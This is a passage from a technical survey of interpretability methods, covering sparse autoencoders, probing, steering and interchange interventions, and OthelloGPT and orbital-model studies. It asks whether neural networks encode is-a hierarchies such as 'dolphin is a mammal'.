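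Words that begin with "a" illustrate how a lost parent concept can reappear. The table shows the share of new words that activated the feature chosen for "begins with a" in the Gemini SAEs.

| Number of features | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

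In the SAE with 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of these words instead. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest one. The limit on active features therefore seems to matter more than the total number of features.

The geography scores do not show that one input activates both a country and its continent, as an is-a link would require of a class and its parent. The researchers embedded each city in two questions, using "what country is [city] in" to test countries and "what continent is [city] in" to test continents. Without such questions, no SAE detected continents reliably. In the species results, the names themselves may reveal the class, since scientific names start with the genus and common names often contain a word such as "dolphin" or "shark".

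The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Peng and colleagues used text, and their largest SAEs had about 20 times as many features as Grandien and colleagues' SAEs, which were trained on images. Peng and colleagues also scored whether a feature was above a threshold, which can hide partial absorption. If a "mammal" feature is weak for dolphins but still above the threshold, it would get a perfect score on their measure but a poor score on Grandien and colleagues' consistency measure.

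Peng and colleagues expect large standard SAEs to reduce the need for special designs, whereas Grandien and colleagues suspect that the sparsity limits themselves need rethinking. Applying all seven measures to SAEs with 131,072 features would help settle this disagreement. So far, the results suggest that an SAE can contain good features for both a class and its parent, but they don't suggest that the relation between the two features is reliable.

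### Building the hierarchy in

A designer can build the links between features into the SAE instead of looking for them afterwards. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, each broad feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when the broad feature is active, so a child feature is never active without its parent. On a language model, this design showed less absorption than a standard SAE in a test on the first letters of words. It also used more similar features for the same sentence in different languages. The features active in English and French differed by an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard design.

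The design always produces a hierarchy, but it does not guarantee that each child is a kind of its parent. For example, one broad feature for marriage had children for engagement and divorce, and divorce is not a kind of marriage. When Grandien and colleagues trained a version of this design on images, many child features matched no recognisable concept. Their version had only 361 parent features, while the language version had thousands, so scale may explain part of the difference.

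The design also allows only one active child per parent, which amounts to an axiom that siblings are disjoint. This axiom holds for "bird" and "mammal", but not for "mammal" and "sea animal", since a dolphin is both. The designer imposes the rule in both cases, so finding disjoint siblings in the features is not evidence that the network itself represents them as disjoint.

### Untrained networks as a control

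An SAE can find sensible features even if the network has learned nothing. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* warns that automatic interpretability scores can mislead, particularly for abstract features, citing *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025). As with probes on untrained networks, an SAE could still find features for individual words, and it might find broader features too. If a random network roughly mixes the vectors of the words in a text, its representations of texts about jazz will resemble one another because the texts share words, and they will also resemble those of other texts about music.

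A tester should therefore train the same type of SAE on a copy of the network with random weights and score both hierarchies in the same way. In the two main studies, Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with two simpler methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, and Grandien and colleagues used random choices of pictures and features. All of these comparisons use vectors from trained networks, so they help to judge the extraction method but cannot show what the network's training contributed.

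### Scoring the match between two trees

After extracting a hierarchy, we need to measure how well it fits the ontology. This is fairly easy with clustering, because both trees have the same leaves. For each pair of leaves, we find the lowest node above both in each tree and record its depth. We then correlate these depths across the two trees. This is a version of the cophenetic correlation, which biologists and statisticians use to judge clusterings.

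In an ontology containing a dolphin, a cow, a robin and a shark, the dolphin and cow meet at "mammal", which has depth 1, and all other pairs meet at "animal", which has depth 0. If a network's tree joins the dolphin with the cow, then adds the shark, then the robin, the dolphin–cow pair meets at depth 2, the dolphin–shark and cow–shark pairs meet at depth 1, and the pairs that include the robin meet at depth 0. The correlation between these depths and the ontology's depths is 0.80. For a tree that sorts by habitat, with the dolphin and shark on one side and the cow and robin on the other, the correlation is −0.32.

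The tree that scores 0.80 groups the dolphin, the cow and the shark together, which the ontology does not. A program that merges two groups at a time has to create some group like this, because the ontology puts three branches directly under "animal". Two further figures are therefore useful. Leaving out single animals and the whole set, the tree contains all of the ontology's groups (one out of one), but only half of the tree's groups are in the ontology. The first figure is fairer for a clustering method.

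Small trees can also match by chance. If we shuffle the four animals over the tree that scored 0.80, the dolphin and the cow will be the closest pair one time in six. With the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a tree whose top split is four against six will separate the vehicles from the animals only once in 210 shuffles. But almost any sensible grouping would separate vehicles from animals, so this split is weak evidence that a network follows a particular taxonomy, and the lower branches are more informative.

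With SAEs, the tester must first match features to concepts. Peng and colleagues chose the feature with the best F1 for each concept, and counted a parent and child as recovered together only if their features were different. Without that requirement, a single feature could count as both "mammal" and "dolphin". The tester can then check what share of the ontology's links appear between the chosen features, and how many links appear that the ontology excludes. It is better to choose the features on one set of species and check the links on another.

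Grandien and colleagues also computed a cophenetic correlation between the depths in each hierarchy and the similarity of the features' pictures. The correlation ranged from 0.02 for fixed groups to 0.25 for nested sparsity. To measure agreement with an ontology instead, a tester would replace the picture similarities with depths in the ontology.

### Groupings that the ontology lacks

Some extracted groups make sense but do not appear in the ontology. In one of Grandien and colleagues' hierarchies, a feature for birds had a child feature for angels, presumably because of the wings and feathers. Another feature grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These look different, but the word "pool" applies to all of them and CLIP learned from captions, so the group follows English vocabulary more than any property of the objects.

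Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in their largest Gemini SAE by looking for pairs in which the broader feature was usually active whenever the narrower one was. One chain runs from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane". This is a correct hierarchy of topics, since texts about Coltrane are texts about jazz, but Coltrane is not a kind of jazz. When one feature is nearly always active with another, the link between them can be is-a, part-of, shared topic or an accident of the data. If every shark in the training pictures is in the water, "sea" will look like a parent of "shark". A picture of a shark on a fishing dock would help to distinguish this co-occurrence from an is-a relation.

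A low score against the ontology can therefore mean that the SAE has absorbed the parents or that the network organises the domain differently. Scoring the same features against a rival hierarchy, such as one based on habitat, can help distinguish these cases.

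## Changing the representation to see whether the network uses it

A probe or a sparse autoencoder can find a representation of "mammal" in a network even when the network's output does not depend on that representation. To test for dependence, researchers edit the activations during a run and compare the output with the output of an unedited run. They can delete a concept, push the activations towards a different concept, or replace some of the activations with those from a run on another input.

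### What each edit predicts

Suppose a language model's vector for "dolphin" carries the concept "mammal". To give the concept some consequences, we can add a few rules to the animal ontology: all mammals and no other animals make milk, all birds lay eggs, and sharks are not mammals. If the model uses the concept as the ontology does, the three edits should have these effects:

| Edit | Change to the vector for "dolphin" | Answer that should change | Answer that should stay |
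|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Delete the directions that reveal "mammal" | "Do dolphins make milk?" becomes a guess | "Do dolphins live in the sea?" |
| Steering | Subtract the "mammal" direction and add the "bird" direction | "Do dolphins lay eggs?" becomes yes | "Are dolphins animals?" |
| Interchange | Replace the part that carries "mammal" with the same part from a run on "shark" | "Do dolphins make milk?" becomes no | "Does 'dolphin' start with D?" |

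Scrambling the whole vector could also change the answer about milk, so a tester needs the questions in the last column too.

Steering can also test whether a network follows an axiom, such as "no bird is a mammal". If we add the "bird" direction without subtracting "mammal", a network that follows this axiom should become less likely to call the dolphin a mammal. The tester should ask about birds and mammals in separate yes-or-no questions. In a fill-in-the-blank question, the probabilities of the possible answers sum to one, so making "bird" more likely would make "mammal" less likely even if the network didn't follow the axiom.

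*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that removal tests whether the information matters to the output, while interchange tests whether it is enough to produce the output. A network that stores "mammal" twice could pass the interchange test but fail the removal test.

### Removing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested removal on BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always naming the most common label. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

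h̃ = h − (w · h)w.

BERT then had to identify each word from its edited last-layer vector. Because deleting any direction may do some damage, the experiment also included deleting the same number of random directions for comparison. Before the deletions, BERT identified 94% of words.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Words identified after deletion | After random deletion |
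|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily read where phrases start, but deleting this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. The row for grammatical role is hard to interpret, because deleting 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors was nearly as harmful as deleting grammatical role. Across six properties, which is a small sample, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the property's importance.

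To check whether the deletion had removed too much, they also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to 97% for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical role, so deleting grammatical role had also removed other information.

Removing "mammal" would carry the same risk, since the deleted directions might also encode "furry". Like Lovering and Pavlick's deletions, the method can also remove too little, because it deletes only what a linear probe can detect. Deleting one concept tests its is-a links only if the tester also checks how the deletion affects the broader and narrower concepts.

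### Steering a child towards another parent

Sakata and colleagues used steering to test links between concepts in four language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B). The concepts came from hierarchies in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The researchers kept only the links that a model got right in a multiple-choice test, so the experiment concerns how models encode links they can already identify.

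Their method starts from the model's own processing. Take the text "Tokyo is part of Japan". Let s be the vector for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer (layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B) and o the vector for "Japan" at a later one (layer 21). The layers in between compute o partly from s. Sakata and colleagues measured how o responds to small changes in s for eight training examples, and averaged the results into a linear map:

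o ≈ Ws + b.

They then ran the map backwards. For each parent c, such as Japan, they took the examples whose parent is c, computed

W†(o − b)

for each, where W† is an approximate inverse of W, and averaged the results. Rescaled to length 1, this average is the direction v_c, which stands for "part of Japan" in the space of the children's vectors. To read a child's parent, they chose the direction with the largest dot product with the child's vector.

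They built a separate map for each domain and level and tested the maps on held-out branches. For locations, they estimated the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The direction for Japan still has to come from examples labelled "Japan", so this tests whether the map transfers to new branches, not whether the method can find a parent without labels.

To steer, they changed the child's vector at every layer:

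h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old).

For Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.085. If the two directions are perpendicular, each edit moves the vector by about 12% of its length. An edit counted as successful if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. The table shows this model's averages over the five domains.

| Source of the directions | Correct parent read | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
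| Child-to-parent map | 75% | 56% |
| Linear classifier | 55% | 35% |
| Average vector of a parent's children | 40% | 16% |
| Random direction | not tested | 0.14% |

The random edits were as large as the real ones, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit. But the 56% figure comes from a lenient test, in which the new parent only had to rank above the old one. In a related test, the edit made the new parent the top choice among all the options in 31% of cases, up from 1%. Sakata and colleagues also applied the same shifts to items with a third, unrelated parent, and 21% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

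The control for reading is less informative than the one for steering. When they shuffled the parent labels of the test items, accuracy fell from 74–84% to under 2% in all four models. This rules out that the method only tells lower levels from higher ones. But they built the directions from the correct labels and shuffled only the labels used for scoring, giving every child a wrong parent. A method that finds the right parent 75% of the time can therefore match the shuffled label at most 25% of the time. A stricter control would also build the directions from shuffled labels, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes.

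The readings from Llama 3.1 8B also contain an error relevant to the running example. The method correctly placed the dolphin under Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but placed Cetacea under "fish" instead of "mammal".

The models seem to have something less general than an ontology's single is-a relation, which works the same way in every domain. With a single map for all domains and levels, reading accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 75% to 66%, and successful steering fell more, from 56% to 36%. When Sakata and colleagues used a map from one domain to steer in another, it almost never worked for some pairs of domains. The directions that affect the output are therefore largely specific to each domain, although the arrangement of concepts within each domain is similar.

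### Readable parents that are hard to change

In Qwen3 14B, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time but steered successfully only 35%. For organisms, the figures were 76% and 12%. Sakata and colleagues interpret this as information that the model encodes but does not clearly use, at least not along these directions.

Their other results suggest that it would be too strong to say the network doesn't use the representation. They repeated the experiment with a simpler prompt that listed statements such as "X is a Y" instead of multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, steering then succeeded 80% of the time on average across the domains, up from 56%. For Qwen3 14B and organisms, steering with even the average vector of a parent's children succeeded 54% of the time, up from 15%. So a failed edit may depend as much on the prompt and the method as on the model.

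The distance between the old and new parent also affects whether an edit succeeds. In a later test with Qwen3 14B, edits that moved an organism to another parent within the same broader group succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 2% for edits that moved it to a parent in a different broader group. The low average for organisms may therefore come mostly from moves between broader groups.

### Do region and continent follow the country?

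These numbers come from the part of the study most relevant to ontologies. If a model represents Tokyo as part of Japan, Japan as part of Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia as part of Asia, then changing Tokyo's country to France should also change its region to Western Europe and its continent to Europe. Changing its country to China should leave the region and continent unchanged.

Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent, then asked about the country, the region and the continent in separate prompts, each with examples showing which level to give. A change counted as successful only if the new answer scored above the old one, and an answer counted as preserved only if it remained the top choice among all the options. The table shows the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on 361 places.

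| Choice of new country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same region (Japan to China) | 0.42 changed | 0.85 preserved | 0.85 preserved |
| Same continent, different region (Iraq to Singapore) | 0.32 changed | 0.55 changed | 0.85 preserved |
| Different continent (Japan to France) | 0.30 changed | 0.56 changed | 0.63 changed |

Without an edit, change rates were near zero in most cases. The results broadly fit a hierarchy. The continent, which was not edited directly, changed in 63% of the cases where it should have changed and stayed the same in 85% of the cases where it should have stayed. In one case, after an edit moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia.

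However, the last row does not fit step-by-step inheritance. If the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent should change only when the country does, but it changed about twice as often. The test used the same places at each level, so in at least 33% of them (63% minus 30%) the new continent beat the old one while the old country still beat the new one. The gap was larger in Qwen3 14B, where the new country won for 2% of locations and the new continent for 51%. On 50 organisms, the new direct parent won in 2% of cases and the new group above it in 80%. An ontology would rule out such a combination, because a panther that remains a carnivoran cannot become a bird.

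A plausible explanation is that the vector for Tokyo encodes "Japanese" and "Asian" separately, and that the direction for "part of France" contains a component common to all European places. The edit would then change the continent directly, rather than by changing the country first. Storing the levels separately is compatible with a consistent hierarchy, since a reasoning program can also store its conclusions in advance instead of deriving them each time. But such a program would update its conclusions when a premise changed, and these models often did not keep the levels consistent after the edit.

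Another explanation is possible because the test compares only two countries at a time. Suppose that after the edit a model gives Japan a probability of 30% and France, Germany and Italy 20% each. Japan is still more likely than France, but a model that derived the continent from these probabilities would give Europe 60% and Asia 30%. To separate the two explanations, a tester could add up the probabilities of all the countries on each continent. A more direct test would be to remove from the edit whatever "part of France" has in common with the directions for other European countries. If the continent still changed to match whenever the country changed, that would support inheritance.

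Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the edit rewrites a whole tree or that its effect spreads through each level in turn. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top answer stayed the same after the edit in 86% of the failed changes across the five domains. For research topics, when all three levels should have changed, the success rates were only 0%, 13% and 17% from the lowest level up. The location results also concern part-of links rather than is-a links, since Tokyo is part of Japan, not a kind of Japan. Both relations are usually transitive, but only is-a lets a narrower concept inherit the properties of a broader one.

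### Swapping activations between inputs

Interchange interventions test the more detailed hypothesis that the network computes its answer in the same steps as a given algorithm. For example, a two-step algorithm could answer Rodriguez and colleagues' question "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The algorithm first sets a variable V to true if a robin is a kind of bird, and then answers "yes" if V is true.

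To test this, the researcher runs the network on a base question, such as the one about robins, and on a source question about birds and orchids, then copies the activations thought to hold V from the source run into the base run. The same swap in the algorithm makes V false and changes the answer to "no". If the network's answer also becomes "no", it matches the algorithm's for this pair of questions. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the answers match. If they match for all such swaps, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

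*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) applied an early version of this test to is-a links, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A dolphin is swimming" implies "a mammal is swimming", but negation reverses the direction, so "no mammal is swimming" implies "no dolphin is swimming". The paper tested whether BERT follows an algorithm that first determines how the two words are related and then reverses the result if there is a negation. The results of swaps at one location in BERT matched this algorithm on some subsets of the examples. There were too many possible subsets to search for the largest one that matched.

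A later method, distributed alignment search, learns where to make the swap. It trains a rotation of the activation space so that a few of the rotated coordinates behave like V, which avoids assuming that V is stored in particular neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applied this method to the same kind of sentences.

Rodriguez and colleagues used a variant of this method on their four models. On a balanced test set, the best swaps agreed with the algorithm 80% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As a control, they replaced "yes" and "no" with the unrelated words "chart" and "view", and agreement was always lower. They then tested the same learned swaps only on pairs where taxonomy and similarity disagree, such as unusual members of a category and similar-looking non-members. Agreement fell to 63–67%.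 With a different measure of similarity, based on word senses, it fell less, from 86–90% to 81–85%.

They conclude that the models' activations entangle taxonomy with similarity. This seems right for the computation as a whole, but the experiment does not show that V itself entangles them. The models' unedited answers also depend on similarity, so a swap could transfer a clean "is a kind of" variable and still produce the wrong answer because a later step relies on similarity.

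### Edits that produce effects of their own

An edit can put a network into a state that no real input produces, and its response may then say little about how it normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when a swap covers only some directions. Here is a small example with three units:

- A is 1 for mammals and −1 for other animals, but no later unit reads it.
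- B is always 0, although the output would react to it.
- C has the same values as A, and the output does use it.

The output is C + 2B, and a positive value means "makes milk". A dolphin scores 1 and a shark −1. Suppose we swap the shark's activations into the dolphin's run, but only along the direction halfway between A and B. The difference of −2 in A is split equally between the two units, so A becomes 0 and B becomes −1. The output is 1 − 2 = −1, the same as the shark's score. The swap changed the output through B, a dormant pathway, and left C, the only unit that the network normally uses, unchanged. The result could therefore wrongly suggest that the experiment had found the mammal direction.

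One check is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers and repeat the swap with the rest. Here only B remains, and it is 0 for both animals, so the effect disappears. A surviving effect would have been evidence against a dormant pathway.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argue that such cases are not necessarily failures, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). They say a genuine representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a swap that includes those directions is not automatically misleading. This is a fair reply, but it means that a tester has to show whether a given swap is misleading.

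Learned swaps can also exaggerate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared them with swapping the whole vector, which requires no training. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole vector. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. The usual training objective selects such parts because it rewards larger effects. Changing only the objective removed most of the excess.

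Sakata and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they did not train their directions to maximise an effect, though they did choose β and the layers partly by how well steering worked. A useful test would be to replace the whole vector for "Tokyo" with the one for "Paris". If the continent still changes more often than the country, the gap comes from how the models answer the questions rather than from the chosen directions.

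### Can any network match any algorithm?

A rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions. Since a network might store "is a kind of" in a curved form, it is tempting to allow more flexible maps between the activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow every invertible map, the test becomes empty, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

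- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activations, the activations identify the input, and a flexible enough map can compute any variable of the algorithm from them. If every output has some activations that produce it, the map can also send every swapped state to one that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself then carries out the algorithm. Pimentel and colleagues raise a similar objection to powerful probes.

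Suppose one algorithm answers "do dolphins breathe air?" by going from "dolphin" to "mammal" to "breathes air", and another goes from "dolphin" to "has a blowhole" to "breathes air". With unrestricted maps, both would match the network perfectly, so the test could not distinguish inheritance from an association with blowholes.

The experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. The task was to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's inner variable records the order of the names. Interchange accuracy reached 100% with flexible maps even in language models with random weights, whereas with linear maps it came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

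Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as an existence proof that relies on an extreme form of overfitting. It does not show that anyone could learn the map from limited data. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, but admit that they cannot formally justify this preference.

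*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but draws a different conclusion from it. It argues that a network that matches an algorithm under some map implements it in a minimal sense, but that the match explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child who can judge whether two shapes or two faces match has really learned "same", the child should also be able to judge whether two arrows match. By this standard, a map for V learned from cows and robins should also work for dolphins and bats. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under edits does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

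Testing on new inputs can catch a map that has memorised its examples, but it does not catch every false match, even when the map is linear. *Parasite Features* tested a rule that English does not have, in which "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". It found a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, that made a small language model behave as if it followed this rule, including on held-out sentences. The map joined a direction that separates men from women to one that switches verbs between singular and plural. Both directions exist in the model, but the model does not normally connect them.

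They found a similar problem with a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. Swapping the supposed carry variable changed the tens digit as expected. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. A model can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use those dimensions.

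Both checks also apply to an ontology. After finding a direction for "mammal" by swapping, a tester can delete it and see whether the answers about milk get worse. The tester can also fit the same kind of map to a false rule, such as "whatever lives in water makes milk". If swaps make the network follow the false rule as reliably as the true one, a high score for the true rule is not evidence that the network uses it.

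## Networks trained on data whose structure is known

A test with a deliberately false rule is useful because the tester knows what the result should be. Testers don't know this for models trained on natural text, so if a method finds no "mammal" concept in a language model, they can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the method missed it. Some researchers therefore train small networks on artificial data whose rules they know completely.

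Suppose we invent a world in which all mammals and no other animals make milk, and train a network on data from it. We then train a second network on the same animals, but with milk assigned at random. A good method should find a link between "mammal" and "milk" only in the first network. If it finds the link in both, the method itself is probably creating it.

The trains experiment also had a known ontology, but a tester can know the rules behind the data without knowing what the network learned, because a network can predict well using a method the tester did not think of. The best-known case of this kind, the board game Othello, shows how easily that happens.

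### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "D3, C5" gives the squares played but not the current colour of each disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million such lists, made by choosing legal moves at random. They did not tell the model the rules or that there was a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on data with no games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

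They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe failed on the untrained network, where a method ought to fail. The probe therefore could not work out the board from just any encoding of the moves.

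To test whether the model used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one disc changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missed legal moves and wrongly included illegal ones. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59), where the model could not have relied on a similar game from its training data.

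### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. They relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes on the same model then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% when the discs were labelled "black" or "white".

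The relabelling matters because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. A linear probe cannot compute this combination, just as it cannot compute "passengers or freight, but not both". The nonlinear probe had probably done the computation itself, by combining "mine" with whose turn it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises this risk for this experiment.

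So the first ontology that researchers tested was close to the network's own, but not the same. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two, yet the network's representation of the board looked nonlinear when described in the first. Comparison with the untrained network could not have revealed this, because it showed only that training had contributed something, not which concepts training had produced.

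The new labels also made editing simpler. When Nanda and colleagues added a single direction to the activations at each layer, the model made 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the model made 0.02 errors per position.

Probe accuracy should be compared with a suitable baseline here too, because many discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a board on which no disc is ever flipped as the baseline. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so it recovers most of the information that flips add. But if errors were independent, a probe that is right about 99.6% of squares would get all 64 squares on a board right only about 77% of the time.

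### Many local rules

An Othello program would normally apply one rule for flipping discs in every direction from every square. The network seems to work differently, at least in part. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is often right, but if D4 is empty and the move was legal because of a different line, it is wrong and other neurons would have to correct it.

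Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether C2 is empty. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. The other neurons may take part in computations spread over many neurons, or follow rules too long for a tree of this size.

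They also switched off the neurons whose rules detect one pattern that makes a square legal. For squares not near the centre, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. This tenfold difference supports the rules, but the model still gave the move a substantial probability in most positions, so it must have other ways of detecting that the move is legal.

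Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. Editing its internal representation of the board still changed its predicted moves late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors per position, so the model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

In ontology terms, the board resembles an ABox, a set of facts about one particular game. The evidence that the network encodes and uses these facts is about as strong as such evidence gets. The flipping rule resembles a TBox axiom, but the evidence suggests that the network uses many special-case rules that together give nearly the same results. A language model could likewise classify animals correctly using hundreds of local rules about fins, fur and suffixes, without a general rule that narrower classes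 inherit properties from broader ones.

Two follow-ups look for more structure than one label per square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate probes ignore the distinction between squares and colours, so they cannot show whether "mine" on A1 has anything in common with "mine" on H8. *MetaOthello* (2026) changes the rules so that the same list of moves leads to different boards. This is a useful control because a probe that relies only on which squares were played cannot predict both boards correctly.

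### Planets and forces

A network may encode a structure without using it to learn something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by training a network further on a small new task and checking how it generalises. If the network has learned a system's true states, it should treat inputs that correspond to the same state alike.

Vafa and colleagues' main example is planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. In Newton's theory, an orbit's future depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which make up the state. The researchers then created 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state, and trained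 a separate copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

They then trained the model to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², and used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One contained a single mass and no distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true states, the program found the correct law all five times.

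The control shows that the program can find the law when the predictions follow it. The five formulas are weaker evidence that the model applies five different laws, because this kind of program always returns a formula, even when the predictions are noisy.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, and training the networks to predict it from 100 examples. They measured how consistently a network made the same prediction for move lists leading to the same board, and how well it made different predictions for lists leading to different boards. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network Li and colleagues used, scored 0.70 and 0.62 if it had first been trained on Othello and 0.71 and 0.84 if it had not, so learning the game did not improve either score.

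Yet on a more natural task, judging which colour has more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Random labels may partly explain why the results differ between tasks. Boards that differ in one square get unrelated labels, which penalises a network for treating similar boards alike. But random labels don't explain why the same board often got a different prediction when its moves were played in a different order. The networks also confused boards more often when the same moves were legal on both, which suggests that they partly group boards by the information needed to predict the next move.

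### Two replies

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the design of the orbital model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the released model, a linear probe explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a model cannot compute distances or forces without accurate positions.

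Liu and colleagues trained new models directly on the coordinates and varied how many past positions the models could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The models with more positions made better predictions. They represented the orbits by their geometry, as Kepler did, while the tester was looking for Newton's forces, so, as with "mine" and "yours", the models used a good description other than the one the tester had in mind.

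The two-position result is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

and the acceleration is the force per unit of mass. A model that sees only two positions has almost no way to predict well except by computing something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues also did not edit the activations, so whether the models use these quantities remains open.

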